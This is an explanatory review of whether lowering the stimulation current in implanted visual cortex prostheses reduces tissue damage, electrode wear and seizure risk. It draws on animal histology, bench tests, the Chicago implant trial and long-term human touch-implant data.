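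Li and colleagues checked the formula against 385 combinations of stimulation settings from 58 studies. About half of the combinations had damaged tissue, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The formula was right for 64%. Most of its mistakes were dangerous, because it classified as safe nearly two-thirds of the settings that had caused damage. The team then trained a program on 13 properties of the stimulation, including pulse duration, pulse rate, hours per day and total daily charge, and it was right 88% of the time. It would probably be less accurate for a new device, because the team chose it partly by its score on the test data, and the random split could put settings from the same study into both the training and the test set.

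### The limits for microelectrodes

For electrodes smaller than 2,000 µm², researchers often use a fixed limit of 4 nC per phase, whatever the charge density. But useful stimulation tends to need about that much or more. Restoring sensation or movement takes 3 to 10 nC, according to *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation*.

The evidence is mixed on whether phosphenes can be produced within the 4 nC limit. Frederick and colleagues calculate that the blind woman in Schmidt and colleagues' 1996 experiment saw phosphenes at 0.4 to 4.5 nC when the negative phase came first. On electrodes that needed more than 30 µA, Schmidt's team put the positive phase first, and the thresholds were 8.8 to 15.4 nC. The Spanish woman's average threshold was 11.2 nC, which would have to fall by 64% to meet the limit. A working prosthesis also has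 to exceed the threshold.

Researchers who stimulate the human brain to produce artificial touch use a higher limit. Stump and colleagues put it at 100 µA with 200 µs phases, or 20 nC per phase, and trace it to monkey experiments in which long-term stimulation did not worsen the tissue's reaction to the implant. Most phosphene thresholds lie between the two limits. There is therefore little need to reduce the current under the higher limit, but under the stricter one a reduction could determine whether many electrodes are safe to use.

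Both limits apply to one electrode at a time. McCreery and colleagues stimulated only non-adjacent electrodes, on a grid with 0.6 mm between neighbours. Electrodes on a Utah array are 0.4 mm apart, and a prosthesis would often need to drive adjacent ones to draw a line or an edge. Each electrode could then stay below 4 nC while the tissue between them receives current from several electrodes.

### One electrode at two currents

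The Chicago implant's electrodes have an exposed area of 3,000 µm², and the stimulator's maximum is 80 µA for 200 µs. Here is what happens to the charge if the current falls by half, with and without a change in phase duration:

| Current | Phase duration | Charge per phase | Charge density | Shannon's k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 µA | 200 µs | 16 nC | 533 µC/cm² | 0.93 |
| 40 µA | 200 µs | 8 nC | 267 µC/cm² | 0.33 |
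| 40 µA | 400 µs | 16 nC | 533 µC/cm² | 0.93 |

With 200 µs phases, lowering the current from 80 to 40 µA does not cross any of the limits. At both currents, the pulse is far below Shannon's line and below both the 20 nC ceiling and the bench limits of iridium oxide, but above the strict 4 nC tissue limit, the limit of platinum, and the rough estimate for iridium oxide in the brain. Halving the current again to 20 µA would make a bigger difference, because the pulse would then deliver 4 nC at 133 µC/cm², which meets the tissue limit and is at the bottom of the estimated range for iridium oxide in the brain.

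Limits like these suggest sharper boundaries than exist in tissue. Going from 16 to 8 nC may still spare some neurons.

The last row of the table has half the current and exactly the same charge as the first. A standard approximation shows how the threshold current falls as the phase gets longer:

threshold current = I₀ × (1 + c ÷ phase duration)

I₀ is the smallest current that excites the neuron with a very long pulse, and c is a time constant called the chronaxie. McCreery and colleagues put c at roughly 100 to 250 µs in the cortex. If c is 200 µs, lengthening the phase from 200 to 400 µs lowers the threshold current by 25% but raises the charge by 50%. This fits the Spanish woman's results with long phases.

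Longer phases are also more likely to damage the electrode because they give irreversible reactions more time. *Anti-inflammatory polymer electrodes for glial scar treatment* recommends phases of 100 to 300 µs partly for that reason. Frederick and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used iridium oxide tips of 2,000 µm² and kept the current at 100 µA. The coating held with 400 µs phases, but with 600 µs phases it came off and the tissue showed damage.

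### Pulse rate and hours of use

The total charge that passes through an electrode also depends on how often it is active:

total charge = charge per phase × pulses per second × seconds of stimulation

Frederick and colleagues used this to estimate five years of use in the Chicago trial. They assumed four hours a day, three days a week and three weeks a month, with 100 pulses per second and each electrode on half the time. This comes to 389 million pulses per electrode, or 6.2 coulombs at 16 nC per pulse.

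A person who wore the device for 12 hours every day would receive about ten times the total charge estimated for the trial. Halving the current would still leave about five times the trial estimate, so longer use can easily outweigh a reduction in current. In the settings Li and colleagues collected, the median daily charge was 0.1 coulombs where stimulation caused no tissue damage and 0.7 coulombs where it did, which suggests that total charge matters. Pulse rate alone did not clearly separate the two groups. These comparisons span very different electrodes and nerves, so they cannot be used to set a daily limit for the visual cortex.

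For the electrode itself, the size of each pulse seems to matter more than the total charge delivered. Frederick and colleagues ran four Chicago stimulators in warm saline at their full 80 µA and 200 pulses per second, continuously for about 24 days, until the electrodes had passed more charge than the five-year estimate. The electrodes' voltages changed by less than 0.2 volts on average, and none failed.

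Stump and colleagues, by contrast, used pulses of 2,100 µA, 21 times the usual ceiling. At 300 pulses per second, about half of the electrodes with the standard coating failed within a million pulses, or just under an hour. Each failed electrode had passed at most 0.42 coulombs in the first phases of its pulses, a fraction of what the Chicago electrodes survived. The two kinds of electrode are built differently, but a gap this large is hard to explain by construction alone.

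A test of even smaller electrodes, 15 µm on a side, suggests the same thing. In *Flexible Polymer Electrodes for Stable Prosthetic Visual Perception in Mice*, researchers sent more than 10 billion pulses through coated iridium oxide tips at 50% and 75% of their charge-injection limit. The impedance, a measure of how strongly the electrode opposes the current, barely changed. So if an electrode already runs well within its limit, lowering the current may prevent very little wear.

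How an electrode is made can matter more than the current it delivers. Stump and colleagues also tested Utah tips with a different metal layer under the iridium and a longer heat treatment in pure oxygen. None of these tips failed electrically in four million pulses at the same extreme current, although half showed damage under the microscope. Electrodes can also deteriorate after very little stimulation. In *Explant Analysis of Utah Electrode Arrays Implanted in Human Cortex for Brain-Computer-Interfaces*, the stimulated tips on one array had lost iridium after less than 160 µC each, while a similar array in the same person did not show this pattern.

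Accelerated tests in saline speed up the pulses but not slow processes such as moisture creeping under the insulation or scar tissue forming around the tip. A 24-day bench test can therefore deliver five years' worth of charge without reproducing the other effects of five years in a brain.

### Power and heat

A stimulator uses power to run its circuits and to drive current through the electrodes. Lowering the current reduces only the second use. Hayashida and colleagues measured both on their 64-channel chip for animal experiments. The chip drew 2.27 milliwatts (mW) without stimulation. Each active channel added about 0.021 mW when delivering 40 µA pulses, lasting 100 µs per phase, 200 times a second.

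With all 64 channels active, the chip would draw about 3.6 mW, including 1.3 mW for stimulation. Halving the current could save at most half of the stimulation power, or 19% of the total. With 16 active channels, the saving would be at most 6%. Adding electrodes would not avoid this limit, because they need more chips, each with its own fixed power consumption. Sixty-four chips, enough for 4,096 electrodes, would draw about 145 mW before delivering any pulses. A chip designed for a person might use less power when idle, so lower currents would save a larger share of the total. A closed-loop device would also use power for recording.

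Practically all of this power ends up as heat, but very little of it arises where the current flows into the tissue. Heat in a resistance grows with the square of the current:

heat = current² × resistance × share of time the current flows

Hayashida and colleagues used a 10-kilohm resistor in place of the electrode and tissue. At 40 µA, with current flowing 4% of the time, the resistor would produce about 0.0006 mW of heat, or 3% of the power that the channel added. Halving the current would cut this heat to a quarter. But the circuit runs on a fixed-voltage supply, so the power used for stimulation would fall by at most half, and the rest of the chip would stay as warm as before. In a large implant, heat from the electronics is therefore a much greater concern than heat at the electrode tips.

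A designer could save more power by lowering the supply voltage along with the current. But the voltage has to be high enough for the electrode with the greatest resistance, so a lower average current doesn't allow a lower voltage unless that electrode also needs less.

### What a smaller current must improve, and what it may

If the pulses keep their length and rate, a smaller current through an electrode reduces the charge per phase, the charge density and the total charge passed. It also reduces the voltage needed to drive the current, which could keep some electrodes in use if scar tissue raises the resistance around their tips. The Chicago stimulator has about 3.5 volts available. Ignoring the voltage that builds up at the electrode's surface, it can push 80 µA through at most 44 kilohms, but 40 µA through up to 88. Hayashida and colleagues exceeded such a limit at 80 µA, when their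 circuit ran out of voltage partway through the pulse and the current dropped.

Lowering the current would probably reduce damage to neurons if the original charge was above the harmful level, but a benefit is doubtful if the charge was already below it. Whether the electrodes would last longer depends on whether the original pulses pushed them outside the water window, the voltage range in which they don't split water. Bench tests mostly suggest that the pulses stayed within this range, but measurements in rat brains leave the question open. Battery life may hardly change.

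## What animal experiments show about tissue and electrodes

Tests in salt water can't show damage to neurons, so researchers study tissue damage in animals. They can pass current through some electrodes on an array for weeks or months, leave the others idle, and then compare the tissue around both under a microscope. Damage around the idle electrodes comes from the surgery and the body's reaction to a foreign object. Only the extra damage around the active electrodes can come from the current, so lowering the current can reduce only that part.

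### Loss of neurons in cats

The clearest measurements of this extra damage come from the cat experiment that showed Shannon's rule is too lenient for small electrodes. McCreery and colleagues implanted 15 arrays of 16 electrodes in the sensorimotor cortex, which handles touch and movement. They stimulated eight electrodes on each array for seven hours a day over 20 days, at 50 pulses per second with phases of 200 µs. Each active electrode delivered about 25 million pulses in those 140 hours, or 6% of the number estimated for five years in the Chicago trial.

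The team then stained thin slices of cortex to make the neurons visible and counted those within 250 µm of every electrode. The exposed metal was on one side of each flat shank, and these are the counts for that side:

| Current | Charge per phase | Arrays | Neurons around active electrodes, relative to idle ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µA | 2 nC | 4 | 96% (range 92 to 101%) |
| 20 µA | 4 nC | 8 | 94% (range 88 to 99%) |
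| 40 µA | 8 nC | 3 | 65% (range 49 to 81%) |

Tissue around the arrays at 20 µA lost far fewer neurons than tissue around those at 40 µA, but lowering the current to 10 µA made little further difference. One array at 10 µA had slightly more neurons around its active electrodes than around its idle ones, so differences of a few percent are within the method's error. Only three arrays were tested at 40 µA, but neuron loss was at least 19% around each.

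The electrodes barely changed. Over the 140 hours, the voltage needed to deliver each pulse shifted by no more than 20% on any array, including the arrays where neurons were dying. A prosthesis that monitored only the electrical condition of its electrodes could miss this kind of damage.

Many phosphenes need more charge than McCreery and colleagues tested. The Spanish woman's average threshold was 11.2 nC. It would have to fall by about 29% to reach 8 nC, and even that level harmed the cats' neurons when stimulation ran continuously for hours every day.

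A prosthesis would normally give each electrode some rest, which seems to limit tissue damage. McCreery's group had earlier stimulated cats at 20 µA for eight hours a day over 30 days. According to Rajan, Boback and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of chronic intracortical microstimulation on neural tissue*, one-second trains with pauses between them thinned out neurons mainly within 60 µm of the tip, while continuous stimulation extended the damage to 150 µm. A sphere with the larger radius has about 16 times the volume. Pauses may therefore protect neurons, as a smaller current does.

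An older cat experiment used far larger charges, 52 to 104 nC per phase, but it is a poor basis for a higher limit because later accounts of its results disagree. Rajan and colleagues report that it damaged no neurons, while *Effects of central nervous system electrical stimulation on non-neuronal cells* reports neuron damage that depended on both charge and charge density.

### Surviving neurons that respond less

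Long stimulation can also make living neurons harder to excite. In three cats, McCreery and colleagues recorded from the pyramidal tract, a bundle of nerve fibres that carries signals from the cortex down through the brainstem. At the start, less than 8 µA in the cortex could produce a response in the tract, and this was still true after 140 hours of stimulation at 10 µA. But after 140 hours at 20 µA in one cat and 40 µA in another, producing a response took more than 15 µA.

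After stimulation at 20 µA, the current needed for a response had roughly doubled, although few neurons around electrodes used at that current had died. A loss of excitability may be an earlier sign of harm than a loss of cells. The experiment used only one cat at each current, so it cannot show the exact current at which the effect begins.

According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, the effect can set in after as little as seven hours of continuous stimulation at 4 nC. McCreery, Bullara and Agnew (1986), in *Neuronal activity evoked by chronically implanted intracortical microelectrodes*, found that excitability recovered after long stimulation, except after 24 hours at 320 µA, which left it depressed for at least 7 to 12 days.

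When a phosphene produced by a prosthesis fades, the obvious remedy is to increase the current, but that could depress the neurons further. A method that produced the same response with less current might avoid this cycle. This is one of the better arguments for a smaller current, though the evidence comes from a few cats and from a part of the cortex not involved in vision.

### Six months of stimulation in monkeys

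Rajan and colleagues found much less harm from stimulation, even at higher currents. They placed two Utah arrays in each of three monkeys, in the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the hand. For six months, they stimulated for four hours a day, five days a week, at 10, 20 or 100 µA, so each 200 µs phase delivered 2, 4 or 20 nC. The trains ran at 300 pulses per second for one or five seconds, with pauses either as long as the train or three times as long.

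A pathologist who did not know which electrodes had been active graded the tissue around their tips. The team identified about 40 samples from active electrodes and 39 from idle ones. Only one of the seven stimulation regimes, five-second trains at 20 µA with long pauses, showed significantly more gliosis, a build-up of the brain's immune cells. The regimes at 100 µA did not, although damage from current should increase with the current. Seven comparisons also have a roughly 30% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The monkeys still picked up raisins, grapes and slices of apple as deftly as before.

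The researchers also tracked the electrodes' impedance and the voltage needed to drive each pulse. Both fell during the first 10 to 12 weeks of the six months, then levelled off. The size of the fall depended on the current and, to a lesser degree, on the length of the pulse trains. Current therefore changes the boundary between electrode and tissue, but the change was small.

The tissue results are weaker evidence for the safety of 100 µA than they first appear. The team counted neurons only at 20 µA, in nine samples from active electrodes and nine from idle ones. In the cat experiment, the average loss at that current was about 6%, almost certainly too small to detect with so few samples. At 100 µA there were just eight samples, and none had the stain that reveals neurons. The monkey and cat results are therefore compatible. The monkeys' pulses also began with the positive phase, which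 excites neurons less effectively and, Rajan and colleagues suggest, may also be less damaging.

Total current caused a separate problem. The monkeys' muscles contracted rhythmically when many electrodes delivered strong current at once, so the team staggered the stimulation trains to keep no more than 12 electrodes per array active at a time. Spreading the current over more electrodes would lower the current at each one but would not relieve a limit on total current.

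Experiments that test function instead of counting cells have also been fairly reassuring. *The functional consequences of chronic, physiologically effective intracortical microstimulation* (2011) reports that arrays in the motor cortex of cats could still trigger muscle responses and record neurons after a long series of stimulation sessions. Rajan and colleagues add that the number of neurons the arrays could record in those cats fell by similar amounts with and without stimulation.

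### Damage around idle electrodes

The monkeys in the six-month experiment suffered considerable damage from the arrays rather than from the current. The cortex under the arrays had shrunk to about 70% of its normal thickness, and neurons were missing from every layer. The loss was not concentrated around the electrode tips, where current would have caused it. The pathologist attributed most of the damage to inserting the arrays and pulling them out, which tears tissue that has stuck to the electrodes.

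The cortex may lose more neurons the longer an array stays implanted. Patel, Welle and colleagues (2022), in *Utah Array Characterization and Histological Analysis of a Multi-Year Implant*, studied one monkey whose four Utah arrays had been used mainly to read out finger movements. Two arrays had been in place for 848 days and two for 590. Around two arrays that were still in the cortex, the team counted neurons at three depths in squares of tissue 400 µm wide, centred on the electrode holes. These squares contained 63% fewer neurons than undamaged tissue nearby.

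This figure comes from a single animal in poor health, so it may not be typical. The area it describes still matters, because neurons can be lost throughout the tissue between electrodes. Patel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that neuron density is lower within about 200 µm of a silicon shank. The electrodes of a Utah array are 400 µm apart, so the affected zones around neighbouring electrodes meet.

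A rough calculation can compare the neurons lost to the implant with those lost to stimulation. Suppose the implant alone leaves 37 of every 100 neurons, as in Patel and colleagues' monkey, and stimulation then removes the same share of the survivors as it did in the cats. About 24 would remain at 40 µA and about 35 at 20 µA. Halving the current would save 11 neurons in every 100, compared with the 63 lost to the implant alone, but it would still increase the number of survivors by nearly half. The calculation mixes two species and two kinds of electrode, so it can only indicate the scale of the losses.

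### Three years with 1,024 electrodes in the visual cortex

*Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the longest test of a large implant for vision. The team implanted 16 Utah arrays, each with 64 electrodes, in each of two sighted monkeys, L and A. Fourteen arrays lay in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and two in a later visual area called V4. Wires ran from the arrays to a titanium connector on the skull. In an earlier study, the same monkeys had recognised letters that the team drew with several phosphenes at once.

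To find thresholds, the researchers trained the monkeys to keep their eyes on a central dot. On half of the trials, they sent a train of pulses through one electrode, and the monkey earned a reward for looking towards the phosphene within a quarter of a second. On the other half, they sent no current, and the monkey had to keep looking at the dot. The pulse train was the same as the Spanish team's standard one, and the current ranged from 1 to 210 µA.

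| Monkey | Days after surgery | Tested electrodes that produced a phosphene | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 229 to 246 | 134 of 137 (98%) | 19 µA |
| L | 845 | 53 of 219 (24%) | 80 µA |
| A | 47 to 64 | 185 of 198 (93%) | 65 µA |
| A | 144 to 166 | 13 of 280 (5%) | 60 µA |

The thresholds cover only electrodes that worked in both periods, 27 in monkey L and 12 in monkey A. The percentages come from a varying set of electrodes, because the team chose which ones to test based on the shapes it wanted to draw. But the fall from above 90% to 24% and 5% is far too large for that choice to explain.

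In monkey L, the average threshold rose from about 3 nC per phase, which is below the strict 4 nC limit for tissue, to almost 14 nC, more than three times that limit. In monkey A, nearly all the electrodes failed within six months of surgery, while thresholds on the few that still worked stayed level. The average threshold can therefore stay stable while most of an array fails, because failed electrodes drop out of the average.

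Recordings deteriorated too. About ten weeks after surgery, more than 95% of the electrodes in both monkeys picked up a clear response to a flashed checkerboard, but that share fell over the following months. The number that recorded strong impulses from neurons fell from 313 to none by day 1,299 in monkey L, and from 159 to none by day 145 in monkey A. In monkey A, this loss coincided with the collapse in phosphenes.

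Broken connections can account for only a small part of the decline. Very high impedance usually means a broken electrode or wire, and the number of such electrodes rose from 22 to 98 in monkey L and from 6 to 34 in monkey A, out of 1,024 in each animal. Chen and colleagues also picked low-impedance electrodes for the phosphene tests, so the current was probably still reaching the electrode tips.

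The tissue had changed far more than the wiring. When the team removed the implants, they found a mass of scar tissue around most of the arrays and wires. It had pressed dents into the cortex that were 1.7 to 3.3 mm deep in monkey L and 1.9 to 5.3 mm deep in monkey A, deeper than the length of the 1.5 mm electrodes. The researchers examined slices of monkey L's brain and found damage through the full thickness of the visual cortex and into the white matter below.

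The damage had also impaired the monkeys' natural sight. Two to three years after surgery, they noticed only about 64% of small grey dots in the region of the visual field that the implanted cortex represents, compared with about 91% in the rest of the tested field, and they reacted more slowly in that region. A blind user has no such sight to lose, but a prosthesis still needs that cortex to be healthy.

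Current is an unlikely cause. The threshold tests in monkey A used each electrode in 4.5 sessions on average, with at most 20 trains per session, or about 15 seconds of stimulation in total. The letter experiments added more, but still far less than the 140 hours in McCreery's cats. Chen and colleagues also found no difference in recording quality between electrodes that had delivered current and those that had not. They could not make the same comparison for phosphenes, because testing whether an electrode still produces one requires stimulating through it.

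A single array would probably have given better results. The arrays sat unusually close together, and tissue glue, which may have been toxic, fixed them to the cortex and joined them into one rigid platform about 3 cm long. The wires also had little slack to absorb movement between the skull and the brain. Chen and colleagues consider the implant's volume and stiffness a likely cause of the scarring. If they are right, adding arrays to get more phosphenes can destroy the tissue that produces them, and better materials or surgery would do more to prevent this than a smaller current.

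### Failures that a smaller current could prevent

Many arrays fail before slow scarring can affect them much. A research group led by John Donoghue surveyed 78 silicon arrays in 27 monkeys. Chen and colleagues sort the causes of failure the group identified into three categories: mechanical failures of the connector or wire bundle, material failures of the insulation or electrode tips, and biological failures caused by injury during insertion and the immune reaction afterwards. Arrays typically failed within a year, mostly for mechanical reasons such as a faulty connector. According to Patel and colleagues, about 80% of the arrays in the group's work failed completely.

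A smaller current would not have prevented connector failures or torn wires. In the survey's biological failures, the membranes around the brain gradually grew over the array and separated the electrodes from the cortex. One of Patel and colleagues' arrays ended up outside the brain, completely enclosed in this tissue. This process needs no current, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no difference between stimulated and unstimulated tissue. *Scanning electron microscopy of chronically implanted intracortical microelectrode arrays in non-human primates*, which examined eight arrays from monkeys, reports that studies of failing arrays have often blamed scarring around the tips and overlooked mechanical and material causes.

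Stimulation cannot explain most of the material damage to one of monkey L's arrays, although current might be expected to matter most for this kind of damage because it crosses the coating at the electrode tip. Chen and colleagues examined 62 of the array's 64 electrodes under an electron microscope and found that 61 had lost iridium oxide and 57 had broken silicon tips. Only 14 of the 64 had ever delivered current. The microscope cannot show when the tips broke, and some may have broken during removal. Patel and colleagues also found cracks and broken tips on arrays that were otherwise largely intact. They list earlier evidence that the insulation thins and cracks in the body's warm, salty fluid, which damages idle electrodes as well as active ones.

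A strong enough current can still ruin a coating. *Over-pulsing degrades activated iridium oxide films used for intracortical neural stimulation* (2004) describes electrodes that were pulsed in the cortex of cats for up to seven hours at various charge densities. At 3,000 µC/cm², material containing iridium was found in the surrounding tissue. Reaching that density on a tip the size of the Chicago implant's would take 450 µA with 200 µs phases, more than five times the stimulator's maximum. Brief currents that destroy brain tissue may do less harm to the electrode's metal. Researchers sometimes use an implanted array to kill a small volume of tissue on purpose, and *Material damage to multielectrode arrays after electrolytic lesioning is insignificant* found no significant difference afterwards between the electrodes used for this and the others. Neither experiment tested moderate pulses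 over many years.

The animal evidence therefore suggests that a smaller current is unlikely to prevent the common failures. It is more likely to protect the neurons around a working electrode from dying or becoming harder to excite. It could also keep an electrode within its stimulator's limits for longer as scar tissue raises the threshold. Suppose thresholds rose at the average rate in monkey L, from 19 to 80 µA over about 20 months, and the stimulator could deliver no more than 80 µA, like the one in Chicago. If a better choice of pattern cut the current needed by 30%, the electrode would reach that maximum about 11 months later. This estimate assumes that the threshold rises steadily and the electrode keeps working, but most of monkey L's electrodes stopped working.

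In rats with electrodes at every depth of the touch cortex, thresholds instead fell for the first seven weeks, then stayed level or rose for up to 40 weeks, depending on the layer. The rise was most consistent in the outermost and deepest layers, according to *The Long-Term Stability of Intracortical Microstimulation and the Foreign Body Response*. Placing the electrode tips at a depth where thresholds rise less might avoid part of the increase that a smaller current would otherwise have to offset.

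A smaller current might also reduce the damage from the implant by allowing thinner electrodes. McCreery and colleagues point out that smaller contacts fit on smaller shanks, which should injure less tissue during insertion and could sit closer together. Smaller contacts raise the charge density, but at half the current, a contact with half the area would run at the same charge density as before. The benefit would depend on engineers redesigning the electrode for the lower current.

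## What happened to people with implants over months and years

About 40 people are known to have had electrodes in or on the visual cortex. Researchers cannot count the neurons around electrodes in a living person, so they track seizures, thresholds, the share of electrodes that still work and, when surgeons remove an array, the condition of its metal. Seizures are the most serious of these signs and the most closely tied to stimulation.

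### Two seizures in the Chicago trial

Electrical stimulation can start a seizure, in which large groups of neurons fire together abnormally and the activity can spread through the brain. A common warning sign is an after-discharge, abnormal rhythmic activity that continues after the stimulation stops.

Stephan and colleagues watched for such activity in the first two recipients of the Chicago implant, a 53-year-old man with 400 electrodes and a 65-year-old man with 512. The implant cannot record from the brain, so the team placed electrodes on the scalp at the back of the head and collected more than 330 hours of electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings over three years. Each man wore a button around his neck that stopped the stimulation, and the staff had buttons too.

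The first man's EEG looked normal on 57 of his 80 days of testing. On another 19 days it showed ordinary responses, which began and ended with the stimulation. He had seizure-like activity on three days and a seizure on one. Tests of single electrodes or pairs took up most of the time and usually produced no visible response in the EEG.

The team saw seven after-discharges, six after direct stimulation and one while the camera was controlling the implant. Most lasted two or three seconds, but some continued for minutes. The risk of a seizure rose if an after-discharge lasted longer and the man kept seeing phosphenes. Lingering phosphenes were not alarming by themselves. In one series, they lasted up to 14 seconds although the EEG had already returned to normal.

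The first man had his seizure while the team was retesting arrays that had never produced a phosphene. They stimulated all 16 electrodes of an array at 60 µA, using one-second trains of 200 pulses per second with 200 µs phases. One array now produced a phosphene the size of a golf ball. Another produced nothing the man could see, but the second train set off a brief after-discharge. The team gave a third train less than a minute later, and only then recognised that he was having a seizure. The man saw diffuse flashes and stayed aware throughout. The seizure ended a minute and a half after he received an anti-seizure drug as a nasal spray, and the trial's rules then barred further testing for two months.

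The second man had his seizure at 29 µA, less than half that current, although the team was by then restricting strong stimulation and the use of many electrodes. They were alternating between two arrays to compare the positions of their phosphenes when after-discharges appeared and grew into more than a minute of seizure activity. The staff stopped the stimulation. About a minute later the man reported a flashing light, but he had no other symptoms and needed no drug. The team realised this had been a seizure only when they reviewed the recording several days later.

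### Why a low current was not enough to prevent a seizure

Both currents were ordinary for electrodes inside the cortex. Even the higher one was below the Spanish woman's average threshold.

The combined stimulation was much stronger. In the first man's seizure, 16 electrodes at 60 µA delivered 192 nC in every round of pulses, about as much as a surface contact delivers at 1 mA. The team had started the electrodes 62 µs apart. Because each phase lasted 200 µs, at most four electrodes would have been in their first phase at once, which limits the peak current to about 240 µA. But all 16 first phases were over in little more than a millisecond. Neurons add up their inputs over longer periods than that, so the whole round probably acted on the cortex as one strong stimulus.

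The risk of a seizure may depend more on how concentrated the current is than on the total. In another session, the same man received 45 µA through each of 56 electrodes on 14 arrays. The total was 2,520 µA, compared with 960 µA through a single array when he had the seizure, but each array carried an average of 180 µA. His EEG showed only ordinary responses and settled as soon as the stimulation stopped. This is weak evidence because it compares two sessions in one man, held on different days. If the pattern holds, a method like the one in the 2026 experiment would reduce the risk mainly by lowering the combined current of neighbouring electrodes.

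Repeated stimulation also contributed. Stephan and colleagues describe rare cases in which a stimulus had no visible effect on the EEG the first time but caused an after-discharge or even a seizure the second time. The first man's seizure came minutes after a separate after-discharge that lasted about half a minute. The team now considers it prudent to stop testing for the rest of the day after such an event.

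He had also slept badly. He rated his sleep that night 4 out of 10, compared with his usual 7, and it was the first poor night he had reported in the trial. Doctors deprive epilepsy patients of sleep when they want to provoke a seizure for diagnosis. A current that is safe one day may therefore be less safe after a bad night's sleep, and a fixed limit on current can't account for that.

Stimulation through a single electrode can start a seizure. In Schmidt and colleagues' 1996 experiment, the blind woman saw a tiny grey-white phosphene that kept growing and brightening after the current had stopped. It flickered in colours and filled half of her visual field for several minutes. Weeks later the researchers tried the electrode again, got the same result, and stopped using it.

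No trial has compared seizure rates at two currents in the same people, so the size of the benefit from a given reduction is unknown. Lower current should still help, because the Chicago team's after-discharges occurred when stimulation was well above threshold, when whole arrays were stimulated, or during camera use. Stimulating single electrodes near threshold caused almost no problems.

Recording from the cortex could make as much difference to safety as the reduction in current. When a team searches for a threshold, it raises the current until the person sees something. But some electrodes lie outside the visual areas and will never produce a phosphene, so the search can reach strong currents without any warning from the person. The array that caused the first man's seizure produced no phosphenes. A device that records through its own electrodes, as the Elche array does, might detect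 a strong response in the cortex even when the person sees nothing. Stephan and colleagues expect electrodes inside the cortex to detect seizure activity more easily than electrodes on the scalp, and they want future implants to both stimulate and record. The deep-learning method also needs these recordings, so the same hardware could serve both purposes, although the present Chicago implant could not run the method.

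### How common seizures have been

Stephan and colleagues report that stimulation caused seizures in eight of the 40 people known to have received electrodes in or on the visual cortex. One of the eight died. Members of the same group had also interviewed 12 of 16 recipients, or their families, and three of the 12 reported generalised seizures, which involve the whole brain.

The resulting rate of 20% is a poor estimate of the seizure risk with a new device. It combines implants from the 1960s onwards, including surface electrodes that needed milliamperes of current. The researchers also knew of only four studies that had recorded EEG during stimulation. The others probably missed mild seizures, since the second Chicago recipient's nearly went unnoticed even with an EEG running. The true share of people who had any seizure may therefore be higher than 20%, but the share who would have a dangerous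 one under modern precautions is probably lower.

Some seizures would occur even without stimulation. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reviews BrainGate, a trial in which arrays read signals from the brain so that people with paralysis can control a computer. Two of its 14 participants had seizures four days after surgery. Both had previously suffered a traumatic brain injury, and their preventive medication was missing or interrupted. The blind man in the 2026 experiment had lost his sight through a traumatic brain injury, so lowering the current would not remove all of the seizure risk for patients like him.

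Before the operation, the Chicago team would exclude anyone with a history of seizures, record a long EEG and consider preventive medication, although its first participant could not tolerate the medication. During testing, the team recommends keeping a fast-acting drug within reach and asking participants about their sleep. It advises against stimulating through many electrodes at once and suggests interleaving the pulses of neighbouring electrodes. It would also record an EEG whenever the current, the pulse rate, the length of the pulse trains or the number of active electrodes increases.

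This is harder to arrange outside a laboratory. The wearer chooses where to point the camera, and a bright or crowded scene could repeatedly switch on many neighbouring electrodes. The team could not record an EEG while the first man walked about, and they worry that a user may not notice an after-discharge and so may not press the button. Stephan and colleagues suggest lower currents for groups of nearby phosphenes. They also think gentler stimulation might produce more natural vision by adjusting the brain's own activity instead of overwhelming it. They expect this would take more electrodes, placed closer together, which would offset some of the current saved on each one.

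### Up to ten years of stimulation in the touch cortex

The longest record of stimulation inside the human cortex comes from implants that restore touch. In July 2026, Greenspon, Hobbs and colleagues published *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans*, which reports on five people with spinal cord injuries. Each had two Utah arrays in the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the hand, where pulses produce sensations that seem to come from the hand. The implants had been in place for 2 to 10 years per person, 27 years in total, and had delivered more than 168 million pulses. The researchers recorded no serious adverse events.

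Sensations sometimes outlasted the stimulation. Xing and colleagues reported 53 such events, between 3 and 25 per person. According to UPMC (2026), the medical centre affiliated with the University of Pittsburgh, this happened about once in 23,000 trials. Nearly all the sensations faded within ten seconds, but the longest continued for about nine and a half minutes. None was painful or needed treatment.

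The electrodes slowly became less effective. Their thresholds rose by about 3.5 µA a year, and 64% could still reliably produce a sensation at the latest assessment. In one man, 60% still worked after ten years. UPMC says the decline accelerated late in the study. Short trials could easily miss it. *Explant Analysis of Utah Electrode Arrays Implanted in Human Cortex for Brain-Computer-Interfaces* cites an earlier five-year report on one touch-implant user, which found that thresholds had improved.

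A smaller current gains more time when thresholds rise slowly. For monkey L, a 30% cut would have delayed an electrode from reaching an 80 µA ceiling by about 11 months. If thresholds rose by 3.5 µA a year, the delay would be almost ten years. Many electrodes would fail for other reasons before then, and the rise varied widely between electrodes and between people.

Greenspon and colleagues found no direct harm to the electrodes from stimulation, so the gradual loss looks more like an effect of time in the body. As with the monkeys, researchers cannot separate the effects of time and stimulation using thresholds alone, because measuring a threshold requires stimulation.

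The amount of stimulation was also small by the standards of a visual prosthesis. Xing and colleagues report 623 hours in total, or about 23 hours per year of implantation. All five people together received fewer than half as many pulses as Frederick and colleagues estimated for one electrode over five years of the Chicago trial. Seven active electrodes in McCreery and colleagues' cats delivered about as many pulses in 20 days as the five people received in total.

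The touch study is therefore strong evidence that people tolerate occasional, supervised stimulation for years, but much weaker evidence that they would tolerate using a prosthesis all day. Xing and colleagues warn that the study does not establish a safe dose for continuous use or for any other part of the cortex.

### Damage on arrays removed from people

Researchers can look directly for signs of stimulation once an array is removed. Surgeons in Pittsburgh removed six Utah arrays from two people, for reasons unrelated to current. In one person, the skin had retracted around the connector after about 980 days. In the other, surgeons removed the arrays after 182 days because they were in the wrong place.

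Four of the six arrays had platinum tips and had only ever recorded signals. Their condition therefore gives an idea of what happens without stimulation:

| Platinum arrays, never stimulated | 182 days | About 980 days |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes with damaged tips | 11% | 28% |
| Electrodes with damaged shanks | 2% | 15% |
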